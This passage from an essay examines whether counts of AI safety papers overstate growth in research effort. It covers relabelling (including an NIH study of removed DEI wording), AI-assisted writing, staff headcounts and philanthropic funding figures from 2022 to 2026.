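One project can produce several publications. OpenAI presented its work on following instructions in both a paper by Ouyang and colleagues and a website post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Strauss and colleagues removed duplicates by title, which would not have caught this pair, but their dataset seems to have contained the post and not the paper.

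AI tools can reduce the staff time needed per paper by writing code, running experiments or drafting text. AI companies expect these tools to do much more of the work in future. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. But nobody appears to have measured how much labour these tools save on a typical safety paper. They also replace some staff time with computing, so total effort per paper may fall less than staff hours do.

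Several modest changes can together make the number of papers grow much faster than staff time. The table shows an invented example in which the number of papers triples while staff time rises by half.

| | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-years spent on safety | 200 | 300 | ×1.5 |
| Staff-months per project | 24 | 20 | ×0.83 |
| Projects finished | 100 | 180 | ×1.8 |
| Papers written | 100 | 200 | ×2 |
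| Of these, papers accepted at conferences | 40 | 100 | ×2.5 |
| Relabelled papers from other fields | 0 | 20 | – |
| Safety papers counted | 40 | 120 | ×3 |

In the later year, AI tools reduce the work on each project from 24 staff-months to 20. Twenty projects produce two papers instead of one. The share of papers that researchers get into conferences rises from 40% to 50%, perhaps because they post fewer of them only on forums. Another 20 papers that people in other fields would have written anyway now mention alignment. Staff time rises by half, but the number of counted papers triples because the number per staff-year doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Using the number of papers to measure effort would therefore overstate how much effort grew.

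Computing is probably the hardest kind of research effort to measure, because companies seldom disclose how they divide it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, as *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) recounts. A count of the team's papers would not show how much of that computing it received.

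### Relabelling in health research

Other fields have seen similar changes of wording. *A Map of the Nanoworld* (2005) describes a time when nanotechnology seemed to be everywhere in science, with at least 25 printed journals devoted largely to it. It mentions researchers who scorned the hype because they could not or would not "nanofy" their work merely by making things smaller. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how many researchers relabeled their work.

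A study of American health research measured such a change directly, although in this case researchers were removing words instead of adding them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses software to sort the projects it funds into more than 300 categories, based on their titles, summaries and aims. In 2025 NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" (words related to diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from projects that did not support such activities. The order therefore affected the texts that the software used for its counts.

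Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 projects that continued from 2024 to 2025, looking in particular at those in NIH's category for research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Of the projects whose summaries stayed the same, 99.4% remained in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although NIH was still funding those projects.

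Xie and colleagues checked what the projects were about using records that the order did not affect, such as who had enrolled in the projects' clinical trials and how librarians had indexed earlier articles. They found 20 projects that clearly involved a minority population but whose summaries no longer named it. Seventeen of these dropped out of the category.

Human reviewers also judged a random sample of 50 projects that had lost both the name and the category, without knowing how NIH had classified them. They decided that 42 had met the category's definition in 2024. Two of the study's three reviewers were also its co-authors, and all three knew its aims, but the trial and indexing records support the same conclusion.

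The software had classified the project summaries correctly, but the wording of the summaries had changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects and found that 63 of the new ones, read alone, no longer met the category's definition. The AI safety counts have the same problem. The tracker and Silva and Oduro's study classify papers from titles and abstracts, and a second reader can only confirm that a label fits the abstract. Neither the classification nor the second reading can show whether the author would have described the same work differently three years earlier.

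Xie and colleagues also found a rise in fashionable vocabulary before 2025, which is closer to what has happened with "alignment". The share of new NIH projects containing at least one term from a later screening list rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. Among the same lead researchers over time, use of these terms rose by a similar amount, 9.7 percentage points. A similar rise occurred at the National Science Foundation, which funds other sciences. Xie and colleagues conclude that the words reflect when someone wrote a proposal more than the kind of research it describes.

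A similar test would work for machine learning. It would follow people who published before 2022 and compare changes in how often they use "alignment" with changes in their code, data and experiments. If the word became more common but the experiments stayed much the same, relabelling would be the better explanation. The NIH study also shows the limits of this approach. In 49 of the 70 pairs of summaries, the reviewers found that the researchers had recast aims concerning the population, but one cannot tell from the edited text alone whether the research changed as well.

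### Estimates of staff and funding

More direct estimates of effort also show growth, but less than paper counts do. One public headcount, based on a list of organizations, estimates that technical safety research had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Its estimate for governance, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The table compares these figures with paper counts. Its preprint figures come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which searched arXiv for safety papers and counted each one once.

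| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff (full-time equivalents) | 300 | 600 | ×2 |
| Non-technical safety staff (full-time equivalents) | 100 | 500 | ×5 |
| Safety preprints | 427 | 3,813 | ×8.9 |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 48 | 744 | ×15.5 |
| Safety's share of papers at those conferences | 1.0% | 6.1% | ×6.3 |

Dividing the number of preprints by the number of technical staff gives 1.4 papers per person in 2022 and 6.4 in 2025. Few people do the work of six papers in a year, so most of the authors must be missing from the headcount. This fits with the tracker detecting a link to a safety organization or funder for only 16% of the safety papers from 2026. The increase in papers per person therefore doesn't show that safety researchers became four or more times as productive.

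The headcount covers mainly organizations that describe themselves as working on safety, so it probably omits a university researcher who spends half the week on jailbreaks and half on making models faster. The list also has errors. It counts Apart Research twice and gives 10 technical staff for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where someone at the centre said there were about 18. It gives 15 technical safety staff for OpenAI, while Mentat reports about 200 people in safety roles there. Staff counts depend as much as paper counts do on whether "safety" includes policy, content moderation and routine testing.

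The growth in staff time is probably between the twofold increase in listed technical staff and the ninefold increase in preprints. The headcount leaves out most newcomers, while the number of preprints also reflects relabelling and faster writing. A narrower estimate would require surveying a random sample of machine learning authors about how they spend their time.

Funding has grown quickly too, though mostly after the big jump in papers. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

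The doubling of funding between 2024 and 2025 matches the growth in safety papers at the big conferences. But the new money can't have caused much of that growth, because grantees must hire researchers and finish projects before they can publish. Some grants also cover several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Most of the papers from these grants will appear in 2027 or later.

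Staff time doesn't grow in proportion to funding. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and for higher salaries to compete for talented people. A lab that doubles its spending by raising salaries may still have the same people working the same hours. Coefficient Giving also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which would mean that research is limited more by staff than by money.

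Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving, that add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. Even for a single funder, the total depends on which grants are counted. Manifund gives $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, including some grants outside the technical, security and field-building work covered by the funder's own figure of $351 million.

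Funding and paper counts have sometimes moved in opposite directions. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety fell from a peak of $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. Over the same period, the number of safety preprints rose from 351 to 2,191. The spending series is narrower than Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024, so the fall may partly reflect how the funder classified its grants. A single grant can also distort a year's total. Of the $43.2 million Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2017, $30 million went to OpenAI in one grant.

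The mismatch is even larger for some topics. The same source found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, which had 657 preprints in 2025 alone. It found about $97 million for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Interpretability has surely cost far more than $1 million, because companies and universities pay many of the researchers from their ordinary budgets, and labs can also spend general grants on it.

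Preference tuning is the clearest case of a research topic spreading beyond the organizations that first saw it as safety research. A search of preprints for RLHF, DPO and related terms found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes this growth to the method becoming standard practice for language models and no longer being a distinct safety topic. Preference tuning's share of safety research can't be calculated by dividing the 1,777 papers by the 3,813 safety preprints (47%), because the two counts come from separate searches and many of the preference tuning papers may not be in the safety set.

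### What a rising share at conferences does show

A rising share of papers at selective conferences is good evidence that the research community is giving more attention to safety, although paper counts are not a good measure of how much staff time or money the field receives.

The share of papers about safety corrects for the growth of the conferences and for other changes that affect all of machine learning equally. If every researcher writes twice as many papers, because of AI tools or because they split projects into smaller papers, the number of safety papers doubles but their share stays the same. The share doesn't correct for relabelling, or for safety papers becoming quicker to write than others, for example because testing a chatbot is easier than training a new model.

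Acceptance at these conferences also shows that the field considers safety research somewhat legitimate. ICLR accepts about a third of submissions, and its reviewers come from the whole field, so hundreds of safety papers could not get in if most reviewers considered the subject unscientific. However, reviewers may approve of a paper's method without sharing its author's worries about AI.

Legitimacy can also help the field recruit doctoral students, who need publications to get jobs. But some new authors may write one safety paper and return to other work, so counting papers can overstate how many people have joined the field. Better measures would be the number of authors who publish their first safety paper each year and the proportion of them who publish another within two or three years.
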